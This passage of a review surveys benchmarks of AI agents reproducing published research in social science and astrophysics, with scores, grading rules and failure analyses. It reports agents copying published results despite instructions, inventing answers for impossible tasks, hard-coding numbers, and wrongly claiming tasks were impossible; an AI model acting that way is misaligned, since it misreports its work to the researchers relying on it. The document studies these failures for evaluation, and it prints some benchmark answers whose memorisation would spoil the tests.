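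Another result suggests memorisation. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, where titles and authors' names are normally visible, and both scored 100%. After they removed the identifying details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. They conclude that the agents had partly retrieved or inferred the answers from those details. They may be right, but the share of tasks that Codex failed to run also rose, from zero to 16.7%. Remembered answers could have hidden such failures before, or editing the files may have disrupted some scripts or removed documentation that the agents needed.

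### What happens when the agent can read the paper

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with the original paper, which describes what the code should produce, included in each package as a PDF. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. Codex improved more at getting the code to run, with the share of papers where it failed to do so falling from 27.0% to 5.6%.

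Having the paper made both agents worse on the ten impossible tasks, where the correct answer was "No Data". Without the paper, both had always given that answer. With it, Claude Code did so only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, which over three runs is 11 wrong answers in 30 attempts for Claude Code and three in 30 for Codex. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper when they should have reported that the data were missing.

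Copying also makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret. The correct answer to every solvable task is the published value, so an agent that copies it gets full credit. Copying shows up as an error only on the impossible tasks, which make up less than 5% of the benchmark's tasks.

The researchers then used a new prompt, written as if by the project's principal investigator, to press the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. The agents had the PDF again, so the fair comparison is with the runs where they had the PDF but not this prompt.

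| Condition | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| With the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and the new prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

The prompt made no clear difference to Claude Code, which had already started copying once it had the paper. But with the prompt, Codex almost never gave up on a task any more. Its accuracy rose by nearly nine points, but it also invented answers for four in ten of the impossible tasks. Some of that gain may well come from copied numbers. A benchmark that shows agents the reported results can therefore give a higher score to the less trustworthy agent, which is a good reason to mask those results.

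### Judging a paper instead of rerunning it

In reproducibility assessment, the agent has to decide whether a paper and its code agree, so masking is not an option. Hu and colleagues built REPRO-Bench for this task in 2025 from 112 social science papers, most of them from the large reproduction effort in economics and political science. The agent scores each paper from 1 (irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). The papers' data and code packages are bigger and messier than CORE-Bench's, averaging 4.2 GB and 142 files. Of these packages, 63 use only Stata and 15 combine several languages.

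An agent can rerun the code successfully and still give the wrong score. In one paper with a score of 2, the authors had coded missing values for gender inconsistently, which did not change the main findings. The code runs and its output matches the paper, so an agent that checks nothing else will answer 4. To find the error, the agent has to read the code and check whether each step does what the authors intended.

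An agent that cannot install a library in a rerunning task loses the credit for that task. In an assessment task, it has to decide whether the fault is its own or the paper's, and it may report a sound paper as irreproducible. Hu and colleagues found this mistake repeatedly in their logs. Most often, an agent had not found a file that was in another folder. In one case, two agents concluded that data were missing without searching the package. Stata wrote its error messages to a log file, and agents that saw none on the screen concluded that the script did not produce the published result.

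The best of the three agents that Hu and colleagues tested, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, gave the correct score for 21.4% of the papers, below the 25% that random guessing would average. The team then adapted CORE-Agent into REPRO-Agent by adding a recommended order of work, warnings about common errors, and an instruction to write down a provisional score at the start so that it would always submit something. REPRO-Agent was correct for 36.6% of the papers.

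*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 44.6%, also with GPT-4o. It divides the work among several agents. One prepares the software and a plan, another runs the scripts and saves every result as a file, and a third compares the files with the paper's figures and tables and assigns the score. When the researchers let one agent both run the code and judge the result, accuracy on a sample of 30 papers fell from 43.3% to 30.0%. They say separating the two tasks helps because it keeps long execution records out of the judging stage.

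A baseline for these accuracies is 42.9%, which a program would reach by always answering 4. Of the 112 papers, 20 have a correct score of 1, 36 a 2, 8 a 3 and 48 a 4.

| Agent | Papers with a valid score submitted | Correct, of all papers | Correct, of papers with a valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 60.7% | 20.5% | 34% |
| CORE-Agent | 46.4% | 21.4% | 46% |
| REPRO-Agent | 92.9% | 36.6% | 39% |
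| PaperRepro | 100% | 44.6% | 45% |
| Always answering 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 43% |

CORE-Agent did worse than chance mainly because it submitted no valid score for more than half of the papers. REPRO-Agent did better largely because it nearly always submitted a score. The scores it submitted were right less often than CORE-Agent's, but they included papers on which CORE-Agent had given up. PaperRepro got two more papers right than the constant answer did.

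PaperRepro correctly identified 85% of the irreproducible papers, but only 14% of those with a score of 2, where the agent must notice a small error in code that otherwise works. It also gave a score of 1, meaning irreproducible, to 32 papers whose main findings do reproduce, so about two thirds of its "irreproducible" verdicts were wrong. Problems with installing software, like the environment problems in SocSci-Repro-Bench, caused 14 of these 32 errors, and faulty plans, such as running scripts in the wrong order, caused another seven.

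Some of the benchmark's own scores were wrong as well. Zhang and colleagues found problems in 13 of the 112 entries, mostly by rereading the human reports, and published a corrected version called REPRO-Bench-S. PaperRepro scores 50.9% on it, compared with 45.5% for always answering 4. Zhang and colleagues also grouped the papers by how hard their code is to run, and accuracy fell from 75.0% on the easiest group to 33.3% on the hardest. However, the hardest group also contains more papers with scores of 2 and 3, which are difficult to get right.

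Both teams found that agents were better at judging papers with R code than papers with Stata code, with PaperRepro at 56.0% for R alone and 38.1% for Stata alone. Hu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since Stata needs a paid licence and models have probably been trained on less of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R projects more often make it clear which script to start with, while each Stata project depends on its own setup. The results fit both explanations. Claude Code's 94.4% on Stata tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench suggests that a stronger agent can overcome most of the difficulty with Stata, whatever its cause, when the task is only to rerun the analysis.

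The two benchmarks tested models from different years, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026, so the gap between 93.4% on one and 44.6% on the other does not isolate the difference in difficulty between rerunning and judging. Newer models are much better at a related task, finding errors in public policy studies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026, on cases with a single error each. This measure does not count false alarms, which were PaperRepro's main weakness.

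Economists have started to use such systems on a large scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran theirs on 4,452 replication packages from five journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be anything from a rounding error to a mistake that overturns a conclusion. At this scale, even a low rate of false alarms would cast suspicion on many sound papers.

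## Testing social science findings without the authors' code or with new data

The script for a statistical analysis contains many choices that the published paper may barely mention, such as which respondents to drop or how to code a political party. An agent that can't rerun the script has to make these choices itself, and a different choice can change the result. In a study from April 2026, which they later revised, Kohler and colleagues measured how close agents come to the published numbers without the script.

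### What the agent receives

The study covers 48 papers, 29 in economics and 19 in political science. The Institute for Replication had already confirmed that the authors' code reproduces their results. Most of that code is in Stata or R, and none of the papers relies mainly on Python.

The methods description that the agent gets in place of the paper lists every control variable by name, gives the regression equations, and copies the row and column labels of each table. A language model also picks the least processed data files that would be enough for the analysis. The agent then explores the data and writes one Python script per table to fill in the blank cells.

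The paper and the original code were on the same machine as the agent, but outside the folder it was allowed to use, and the agent had no web access. To check that agents obeyed these limits, the researchers scanned the logs for every file path and web address, had a language model review each run, and repeated any run with a leak. They also looked for results that an agent had typed into a script instead of calculating. They flagged 42 of 335 runs for this, but those runs had lower grades on average than the clean ones, so typed-in numbers probably did not inflate the scores much.

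Memorisation is harder to exclude, because the papers date from 2020 to 2023 and the models' training data run to August 2025. An agent that remembered a Stata script would still have to translate it into Python. The researchers also ran two agents on ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five of them published after the cutoff. They found no significant difference between the older and newer papers, but with so few papers they could have detected only a large one.

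### One regression, from the paper to a grade

Kohler and colleagues illustrate their procedure with *Immigration and Redistribution*, a 2023 economics paper by Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva. In one analysis, these economists compare what survey respondents believe about immigrants with the actual figures for the region where each respondent lives, controlling for individual characteristics. The methods description turns this into an equation:

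Perception*ᵢ* = α + β × ActualLocal*ᵣ₍ᵢ₎* + γ′X*ᵢ* + δ*c* + ε*ᵢ*

Here *i* is a respondent, *r*(*i*) is the respondent's region, X stands for the individual characteristics, δ is a separate constant for each group *c* (presumably each country), and ε is the part the other terms do not explain. The coefficient β measures how strongly people's beliefs depend on how many immigrants live in their region. If β were zero, people in regions with many immigrants would give the same answers as similar people elsewhere.

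The description also includes a rule about which respondents to keep. The agent has to find the matching columns in the survey file, construct each variable, apply the rule, and estimate β along with its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A program then compares each cell with the published table and assigns a grade:

| Grade | Difference from the published value | Points |
|---|---|---|
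| A | Under 2% | 5 |
| B | 2% to under 20% | 4 |
| C | 20% to under 40% | 3 |
| D | 40% to under 60% | 2 |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign | 1 |
| F | No value | Left out of the average |

Published values very close to zero have their own limits, because a tiny absolute difference can be a huge percentage.

In the example, one coefficient is 0.0515 in one version of the table and 0.0529 in the other. The gap is just under 3%, which earns a B, although it is less than a tenth of a standard error and too small to matter to economists. Another coefficient is 0.203 in one version and −0.739 in the other, and it gets an E because the signs differ. Its standard error is 0.0453 in both versions, which is unlikely with such different estimates, so the example may be partly illustrative. If the table contained only these two coefficients, it would average 2.5 points, which counts as a C. A table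 can therefore get a middling grade even if one of its findings has the wrong sign.

For coefficients there is also a statistical measure, the share of estimates that satisfy

|agent's coefficient − published coefficient| / published standard error ≤ 1.96,

which means that the agent's estimate lies inside the published 95% confidence interval. This is a lenient test for imprecise findings. If the published coefficient is not statistically significant, an agent that answered zero would pass.

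### How close the agents came

The researchers tested four models and four scaffolds in seven combinations. The percentages in the table cover only the coefficients for which the agent produced a value.

| Model and scaffold | Coefficients with the right sign | Coefficients within 2% | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 91% | 43% | 35 min |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 85% | 38% | 12 min |
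| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 85% | 34% | 19 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 85% | 32% | 12 min |
| GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent | 80% | 30% | 24 min |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 79% | 23% | 24 min |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 21% | 8 min |

GPT-5.4 in OpenCode also placed over 80% of its coefficients inside the published confidence intervals. The best agents earned an A on more than 20% of the tables and at least a B on more than 60%.

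The sign figures overstate how well the agents did. Most published coefficients are positive, so an agent that always guessed "positive" would be right 68% of the time. Agents also left between 15% and 24% of the coefficients blank. When blanks count as failures, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode falls to 74% and Claude Code is slightly ahead at 75%. Some apparent errors were harmless, though. The researchers informally checked the largest deviations and found that most came from differences in units, such as a paper that reports dollars when the data are in cents.

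The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4 reproduced twice as many coefficients to within 2% in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold. It did better than GLM-5, an open-weight model, in OpenCode but worse in mini-SWE-agent. Kohler and colleagues link OpenCode's lead to effort, because GPT-5.4 read more files and ran more code there. Their regression supports this only weakly. For a given paper, runs that generated twice as much text scored 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference shrank to 0.10 and was barely significant once they controlled for which agent was running.

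In a test with three runs on each of 20 papers, over 80% of tables stayed within one grade across runs, but about half of the coefficients differed between runs by a statistically significant amount. Small differences between agents are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

Agents did better on papers whose original code was in R than on those with Stata code, and better in political science than in economics. A likely reason for the gap between R and Stata is that the Stata papers' analyses were more complicated, since their code packages average about 8,000 lines and the R packages about 1,900. Agents never saw the original code, so trouble reading or running Stata cannot be the reason. More complicated analyses could also explain why agents do worse on Stata papers in other benchmarks. Kohler and colleagues caution that their sample is not random and does not support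 conclusions about the disciplines.

Two of these agents were also tested on SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues for rerunning existing code. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the questions there, but here it got only 34% of coefficients to within 2%. The exact size of this drop means little, because the papers and questions differ, and many of the SocSci-Repro-Bench questions were about plots. But the original code had been shown to work in both studies, so such a large drop suggests that writing the analysis is much harder for the same agent than running it. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex was 31 points behind Claude Code at rerunning but only two points behind here. One likely reason is that an agent writing new Python code avoids the missing Stata licences and outdated packages that often stopped Codex when rerunning code.

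### Missing detail or agent error

To find out why results differed, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agent's script with the original code for the tables that the agent reproduced poorly. A language model then traced each difference to its source. The most common source was an omission or error in the original paper's description of what the code did, followed by mistakes by the agent. Other differences arose because data were missing from the package or because the methods description omitted a detail that was in the paper.

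One paper did not explain how its data file coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat and got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200 and got a B. Another paper reported an F-statistic, which is used to check whether a certain kind of regression is reliable, but did not specify which version. Claude Code used a Python library's default and got a D. GPT-5.4 worked out that it was the Kleibergen-Paap version, which the authors' Stata command produces, and got a B.

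Both cases count as missing detail, but an agent has to resolve them differently. An economist who works in Stata might well guess the right F-statistic. Knowing political science wouldn't help an agent tell whether 100 or 200 stands for Democrats in a particular file, though a careful look at the data might. A low score in this kind of test can therefore reflect ignorance of a field's conventions, too little checking, or bad luck.

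It is also uncertain whether the agents or the papers are responsible for the differences. For one table, the original code used a specialised method to estimate how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, and several agents used a simpler method instead. The automated analysis attributed the resulting difference to the agent when Claude Code did this, but to the paper when GPT-5.3-Codex made a similar substitution. When people checked 49 genuine differences, they agreed with the analysis about the source in 33 cases, disagreed in six and were unsure about ten. Two people who judged the same 27 differences agreed with each other about the source only 48% of the time.

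The share of differences attributed to the agent also depended on which model was the judge. Of 334 differences from a sample of ten papers, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45%. Both judges attributed differences to the agent least often in the runs by Claude Code and by GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, so the stronger agents probably make fewer avoidable mistakes. The exact share that is the papers' fault is still unknown. In their revised conclusion, Kohler and colleagues call poor documentation an important bottleneck alongside the models' ability. A more direct test would give agents the missing details and measure how many results they then get right.

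### Testing a claim on new data

In the study by Kohler and colleagues, the published number is always the right answer. ReplicatorBench, which Nguyen and colleagues released in February 2026, has agents test whether a published claim holds in a different sample, and the right answer may be that it does not. The agent can read the whole paper, including the results, but copying them would not help because the answer depends on data that the paper does not contain.

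The benchmark groups the agent's work into three stages, based on how human teams documented their replications of the same claims. In the extraction stage, the agent extracts 24 details about the original study and searches for new data. In the generation stage, it writes the plan and the code and does the analysis. In the interpretation stage, it gives the verdict. GPT-4o does most of the grading by comparing the agent's answers with the human team's documents.

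The benchmark now has 39 claims, but the published results are for an earlier version with 19. According to Nguyen and colleagues, four of the 19 claims held up in the human replications and 15 did not, although GPT-5's scores are more consistent with a split of five and 14. In the main results, the agent had the human team's analysis code and translated it into Python where necessary.

| Model | Details extracted | Found all the data needed | Plan | Execution | Interpretation | Correct verdicts |
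|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 | 16% | 84 | 96 | 93 | 15 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 11% | 88 | 88 | 76 | 13 of 19 |
| o3 | 61 | 16% | 98 | 96 | 88 | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64 | 16% | 83 | 68 | 55 | 7 of 19 |

Columns without a percentage sign or a count show scores out of 100, which can't be compared across stages because each stage has its own checklist. The scores for extracted details look low, but human experts graded the same way reached only 72. The execution scores look high partly because agents get points for steps such as loading the data, running the main code without an error and filling out a report. On CORE-Bench, where an agent had to report every requested number correctly, GPT-5 with the CORE-Agent scaffold solved only 27% of the hard tasks.

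Finding data was the weakest point. GPT-5 found at least one necessary source for 63% of the 19 claims, but every necessary source for only three. Even this grading was generous, since the home page of the US Census Bureau counted as a match for a specific folder of population estimates, which would leave a human replicator with most of the search still to do.

GPT-5 gave 15 correct verdicts on the 19 claims, at most one more than an agent would get by always giving the more common answer. But that agent would be wrong on every claim where the less common answer was correct, whereas GPT-5's scores imply that it got all of those right and made its four mistakes on the other claims. Nineteen claims are too few to say whether GPT-5 would beat such an agent on other papers.

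Code that ran without errors could still lead to a wrong verdict. The logs for o3 contain 35 runtime errors, compared with 193 for GPT-4o, yet o3 got fewer verdicts right. In one GPT-4o run, the agent translated an R script into Python but left out the step that loads the data, and the script stopped with an error. The agent fixed this by loading data_clean.rds, but the original analysis used data_clean_5pct.rds. Both files existed, so the script ran to the end and led to the wrong conclusion.

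Nguyen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 without the human team's code, which is closer to the task set by Kohler and colleagues. Its plans improved because it spent more time exploring the data before writing its own analysis, but its interpretations and verdicts got worse. Even with the right data, GPT-5 was less likely to reach the human team's conclusion when it had to decide how to do the analysis.

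## Replicating astrophysics papers

Agents that replicate astrophysics papers have to write the analysis themselves, like the agents in the study by Kohler and colleagues. Ye and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, released ReplicationBench in October 2025 to test whether agents can replicate 20 such papers.

The benchmark's creators chose astrophysics because most of its daily work happens on a computer. An astronomer can often start from telescope observations that anyone can download from a public archive, whereas a chemist's result may depend on a laboratory reaction that an agent cannot carry out. Astrophysicists also have strong norms about sharing code and data.

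Astrophysics is also useful for comparison with ML because the science differs but the programming language is mostly the same. Agents in ReplicationBench work mainly in Python, as they would on an ML paper, but most of the tasks are about stars, galaxies and black holes.

### How ReplicationBench works

Ye and colleagues invited astrophysicists to submit papers and also approached some authors directly. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed and have several numerical results, complete data and an author willing to help. Its main results also had to take less than six hours to compute on an ordinary four-core machine with one graphics processor. A few results depended on simulations that needed a lot of computing, so the papers' authors supplied the intermediate data and the tasks start from there. As a result, the benchmark involves little simulation. PRBench, by contrast, supplies no data.

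Each paper has two to ten tasks, usually written by one of its authors. Of the 111 tasks, 36 ask for summary statistics or direct measurements, 20 involve Bayesian inference, 18 apply ML, 16 load and filter data, 16 fit models to data, and five are physical simulations or theoretical calculations.

A language model masks the results by copying the paper in paragraph-sized pieces and replacing the numbers that would give away an answer. The researchers then ask a model to search the masked version for any remaining answers. This costs less than $5 per paper.

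Many tasks ask for several related numbers, and the agent gets credit only if every one of them lies within its tolerance. The main score averages over papers, not tasks. If an agent solves *c* of the *n* tasks for each paper, its score is

(1/20) × Σ (*c*/*n*),

where the sum runs over the 20 papers. One task in a two-task paper is therefore worth 2.5 percentage points of the total, but one in a ten-task paper is worth only half a point.

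Each task has a difficulty rating based on how long it would take an expert in the field who had not worked on the paper. The scale is logarithmic and runs from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks). The average rating is 4.1, and only 13 tasks are rated 7 or higher.

Each attempt is limited to six hours, including the model's response time, and five million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The data are already on the machine. The instructions forbid the agent to download the paper's code, copy results from the paper or guess, and require it to return "None" for anything it cannot compute.

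### Three tasks, from minutes to weeks

Ye and colleagues illustrate the range of difficulty with three tasks. In the easiest, rated 1, the agent gets a table from Gaia, a European satellite that measures the positions and motions of stars, and has to count the stars that meet four conditions. A star's parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth circles the Sun, must be positive and more than five times its measurement error. The table must include the star's radial velocity, its speed towards or away from us. The star must also lie within 250 parsecs (about 815 light years) of the Sun, measured along the plane of the Galaxy. The correct count is 864,268.

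Only the last condition needs much astronomy. If the parallax ϖ is in thousandths of an arcsecond, the distance in parsecs is roughly 1000/ϖ, so the condition becomes

(1000/ϖ) × cos *b* ≤ 250,

where *b* is the star's angle above or below the Galactic plane. An agent that leaves out cos *b* counts the stars in a sphere instead of a cylinder and gets too small a number.

A task rated 4 concerns pairs of black holes that merge and emit gravitational waves. The agent starts from posterior samples, a large set of possible black hole populations drawn according to how plausible each is given the observations. From these it calculates how the merger rate depends on the mass of the heavier black hole, and finds three peaks between 5 and 100 times the mass of the Sun. The peaks are at about 9.9, 19.0 and 33.0 solar masses. The agent also has to report the 5th and 95th percentiles for each peak,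 such as 16.7 and 22.2 for the middle one, for nine numbers in total.

The hardest example, with a rating of 9, asks the agent to rebuild the core of Abacus, a program that simulates how matter clumps together under gravity. Calculating the pull between every pair of particles is too slow when there are very many, so Abacus treats near and distant particles differently. In the task, the agent divides the simulated volume into 11 × 11 × 11 cells. For the 124 cells closest to a particle's own, and for that cell itself, it adds up the forces one by one. To stop the force from growing without limit when two particles almost touch, it uses a softened law at distances *r* below a fixed length ε:

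F(*r*) = [10 − 15(*r*/ε) + 6(*r*/ε)²] × *r*/ε³

At *r* = ε the bracket equals 1, and the law joins smoothly onto the ordinary inverse-square force. The remaining cells need a faster approximation, which the instructions break down into six steps. The agent then calculates the same forces by Ewald summation, a slower and very precise method, and finds the relative error for each particle *i*:

*e*ᵢ = |F(Abacus)ᵢ − F(Ewald)ᵢ| / |F(Ewald)ᵢ|

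The correct answer is the median of these errors, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the agent has to reproduce the size of Abacus's errors. A small bug would change the answer, but so would a solver noticeably more accurate than Abacus. Since the instructions spell out the physics, the hard part is mostly careful numerical programming.

### Results in 2025

The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Ye and colleagues tested seven models in their simple scaffold. The table shows the average score, the score counting only the best of several attempts, the share of tasks for which the agent submitted an answer, and the median running time.

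| Model | Average score | Best of several attempts | Tasks answered | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 39% | 88% | 40 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 36% | 89% | 31 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 33% | 93% | 37 min |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 87% | 18 min |
| o3 | 16% | 31% | 76% | 5 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 69% | 18 min |
| o4-mini | 14% | 22% | 61% | 2 min |

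Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that even the best models score under 20%, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 22%. They may have written the abstract before testing Sonnet 4.5, since the next-best score is 19%. They may also be referring to a version of the score that gives harder tasks more weight, on which Sonnet 4.5 got 19%. The averages have an uncertainty of two or three points, so most of the differences between models ranked next to each other mean little.

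The best-of-several scores are much higher than the averages. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can do many of the tasks but not reliably. Scores also fell as tasks got harder, and giving more weight to difficult tasks lowered every model's score by two or three points. At the top of the difficulty scale, this pattern depends heavily on Abacus. Its four tasks average 8.8, so three of them must be rated 9, and only one other task in the benchmark has that rating.

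The researchers also built an extension, ReplicationBench-Plus, to see whether they could produce tasks more cheaply. It has 58 tasks from 11 papers, including the one about black hole masses. The papers were written with ShowYourWork, a system that regenerates a paper's results from its code whenever someone compiles the manuscript. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks and experts checked them. Ye and colleagues found the extension slightly easier, but the seven models averaged about 19% on it, compared with 18% on the original, and its scores can shift by around five points between runs. The ranking of the models changed more, with GPT-5 coming first at 25% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropping to fourth at 19%. If the ranking can change this much between two sets of astrophysics papers, a similar change between astrophysics and another field would be weak evidence of a difference between the fields.

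### Why the agents failed

Ye and colleagues had experts, including authors of the original papers, read the agents' logs, and sorted the failures into three types. Agents gave up too early, misunderstood or departed from the procedure, or could not get a sound plan to work technically.

o3 and o4-mini gave up most often, stopping after a median of five and two minutes respectively, although they had six hours. Agents often wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. Sometimes they submitted a fallback answer or claimed to have found a value by "visual inspection".

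In one log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to select stars from a large Gaia dataset, but its filters left none. It checked the column names, found that the stars' coordinates covered a much larger range than expected, and identified a possible error in its distance calculation. Its correction did not help, and after several more attempts it switched to a simpler method that gave the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues class this as a technical failure, but the agent also abandoned the correct method when it got stuck. An astronomer might have spotted the problem sooner, though unexpected units and empty filter results are common in all kinds of data work.

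Agents giving up explains part of the gap between models, but not why all the scores were low. Dividing each model's score by the share of tasks it answered gives between 20% and 25% for all seven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered almost every task and was wrong about four times out of five. These adjusted scores are only a rough comparison, because agents were more likely to attempt the easier tasks, which probably raises the adjusted scores of models that answered fewer.

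Errors of concept or procedure are the type most closely tied to astrophysics. In one paper, astronomers split each line in the spectrum of galaxies' light into a narrow part and a broad part, which trace different gas. They do this to describe the gas behind the broad part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this split fairly well in the first task. The next task was to use the split to estimate how much dust dims the light. Although it was explicitly told to reuse the split, the model wrote new code that fitted each line with a single curve and recorded the broad part as undetected.

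The mistake carried over into a later task on the mass and energy of the gas, where the agent took the brightness, size and speed from the broad part but the dust correction and electron density from the single-curve fit. Its code made the mass of the gas proportional to brightness divided by density, so a density twice the correct value would have halved the mass. The program returned numbers, but they mixed properties of different gas. An astrophysicist would see that this makes no sense, but Ye and colleagues say such errors are not necessarily obvious to other people. The agent could have avoided this one by following its instructions.

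In another case, o3 had to compare increasingly complex models for calibrating a radio receiver by their Bayesian evidence, which rewards a good fit and penalises unnecessary complexity. The paper contains the equation. The agent used a different one,

−½ *N* ln(RSS/*N*) − ½ *M* ln *N*,

where *N* is the number of data points, *M* the number of parameters and RSS the sum of the squared errors. This is a form of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula in statistics. The evidence rose and fell roughly as it should, but the peak was in the wrong place. The paper's author wrote that the agent had got the "spirit" of the task right, but it earned no credit because the benchmark grades only the final numbers. The error did not come from ignorance of astrophysics. The agent may have reached for a formula that it had seen often in training, which would be a case of familiarity leading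 it astray.

Most of the technical failures could have happened to any programmer. For a paper that uses large simulation files in GRAFIC, a specialised format, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a script that seemed to hang. It added messages to find out where the script stopped, guessed that a Fourier transform was slowing it down, and tried a faster library, but its scripts never became efficient enough for the available time and memory. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop of more than ten tool calls that contained no code. Knowledge of the field's software, though not of its science, matters somewhat more when an agent misuses an astronomy package or cannot read an old data format.

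Ye and colleagues describe these types of failure but don't count them, so the share that came from a lack of astrophysical knowledge is unknown. Their experts did rate three models from 1 to 5 on how well they understood the task and, separately, on how well they carried it out.

| Model | Understanding the task | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.26 | 3.39 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
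| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.08 | 2.81 |

All three scored higher for understanding, though the gap is small for two. The ratings probably make the agents look better than they were, because authors with several papers in the benchmark rated only their highest-scoring paper.

### Results in 2026

Newer results suggest that missing knowledge was not the main obstacle. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format called Harbor and tested eight models on 54 of them. They ran each model in Terminus-2, a scaffold in which the agent works only through a command line, and in the scaffold made by the model's own developer, such as Codex for OpenAI's models. The scores on the Harbor version of ReplicationBench were as follows.

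| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.1% | 4.1% |

GPT-5.4 in Codex scored almost three times as much as the best agent of 2025. It could probably score higher, because Shi and colleagues ran it at its default, medium reasoning effort. It is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

The Harbor version has 90 tasks, which are all the tasks from 17 of the 20 papers that Ye and colleagues chose. They are rated about as difficult as the full set, with an average of 4.2 compared with 4.1. In the original test, an agent could work through a paper's tasks in one session, so an early mistake could spoil later answers, as it did with the galaxy spectra. The Harbor version runs each task separately, which prevents this but may force the agent to repeat earlier steps.

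These differences make the comparison with 2025 inexact, but they do not affect the comparison between the two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 35 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. Because the model was the same in both, a lack of astrophysics knowledge cannot explain most of its failures in Terminus-2, unless Codex helped it look up what was missing. The gap is also unusually large, since Shi and colleagues estimate that Codex adds about nine points over Terminus-2 across all 54 benchmarks.

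Their explanation fits the failures that Ye and colleagues saw. Codex lets a model keep checking and correcting its work, while Terminus-2 makes it plan, carry out the plan and finish in a fixed order. GPT-5.4 also gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2. But the better scaffold did not help GPT-5-nano, a weak model.

Internet access may also have helped. Terminus-2 has no built-in web tools, and Shi and colleagues warn that agents with unrestricted access can sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. This is a general warning, not a finding about the astrophysics tasks, but the papers and the benchmark's data are public. Masking the manuscript therefore protects the answers only if the agent cannot find the original.

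Agents may fail some of the tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. Shi and colleagues found that five of the 90 consistently ran out of time when they checked the conversion, and they suggest these could be dropped. In their analysis of all eight models, 11 tasks had the same score for every combination of model and scaffold. GPT-5-nano solved only about four tasks, so most of these 11 were probably tasks that no agent solved.

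### Guessing and copying

Ye and colleagues tested for memorisation by removing the models' tools for running code and requiring a best guess for every task. A model that still gives the right number must have memorised it, worked it out from general knowledge or guessed it by chance. For each model, the table shows its higher score on this test, with or without extended reasoning, next to its normal score and its score when the researchers left the results in the paper.

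| Model | Normal score | Without running code | With results unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 8.1% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% | 16% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% | 23% |

All the rates without code are below 9%, and Ye and colleagues conclude that leaked answers are not a concern, although they caution that the true effect could be larger. But o3 and o4-mini got more than half as many points by guessing as they did with six hours and a computer, and GPT-5 got about a seventh as many.

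Some of these correct guesses may not come from having seen the paper. For example, one task asks for the Sun's height above the Galaxy's midplane, which many other studies have also estimated. Even if all the correct guesses in 2025 came from recall, recall at that rate would explain only a small part of the 60.7% that GPT-5.4 later reached, though newer models may remember more.

Leaving the results in the paper had a much larger effect on some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19% to 46%, more than twice the best score any model got with the results masked, which would have put it far ahead of the other six. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained between seven and nine points, while GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models gained nothing. The instructions forbade copying, but agents often copied the answer after several failed attempts to compute it. These figures come from a single run,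 so small changes may be chance, but the jump for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too large for that.

### Machine learning tasks in astronomy

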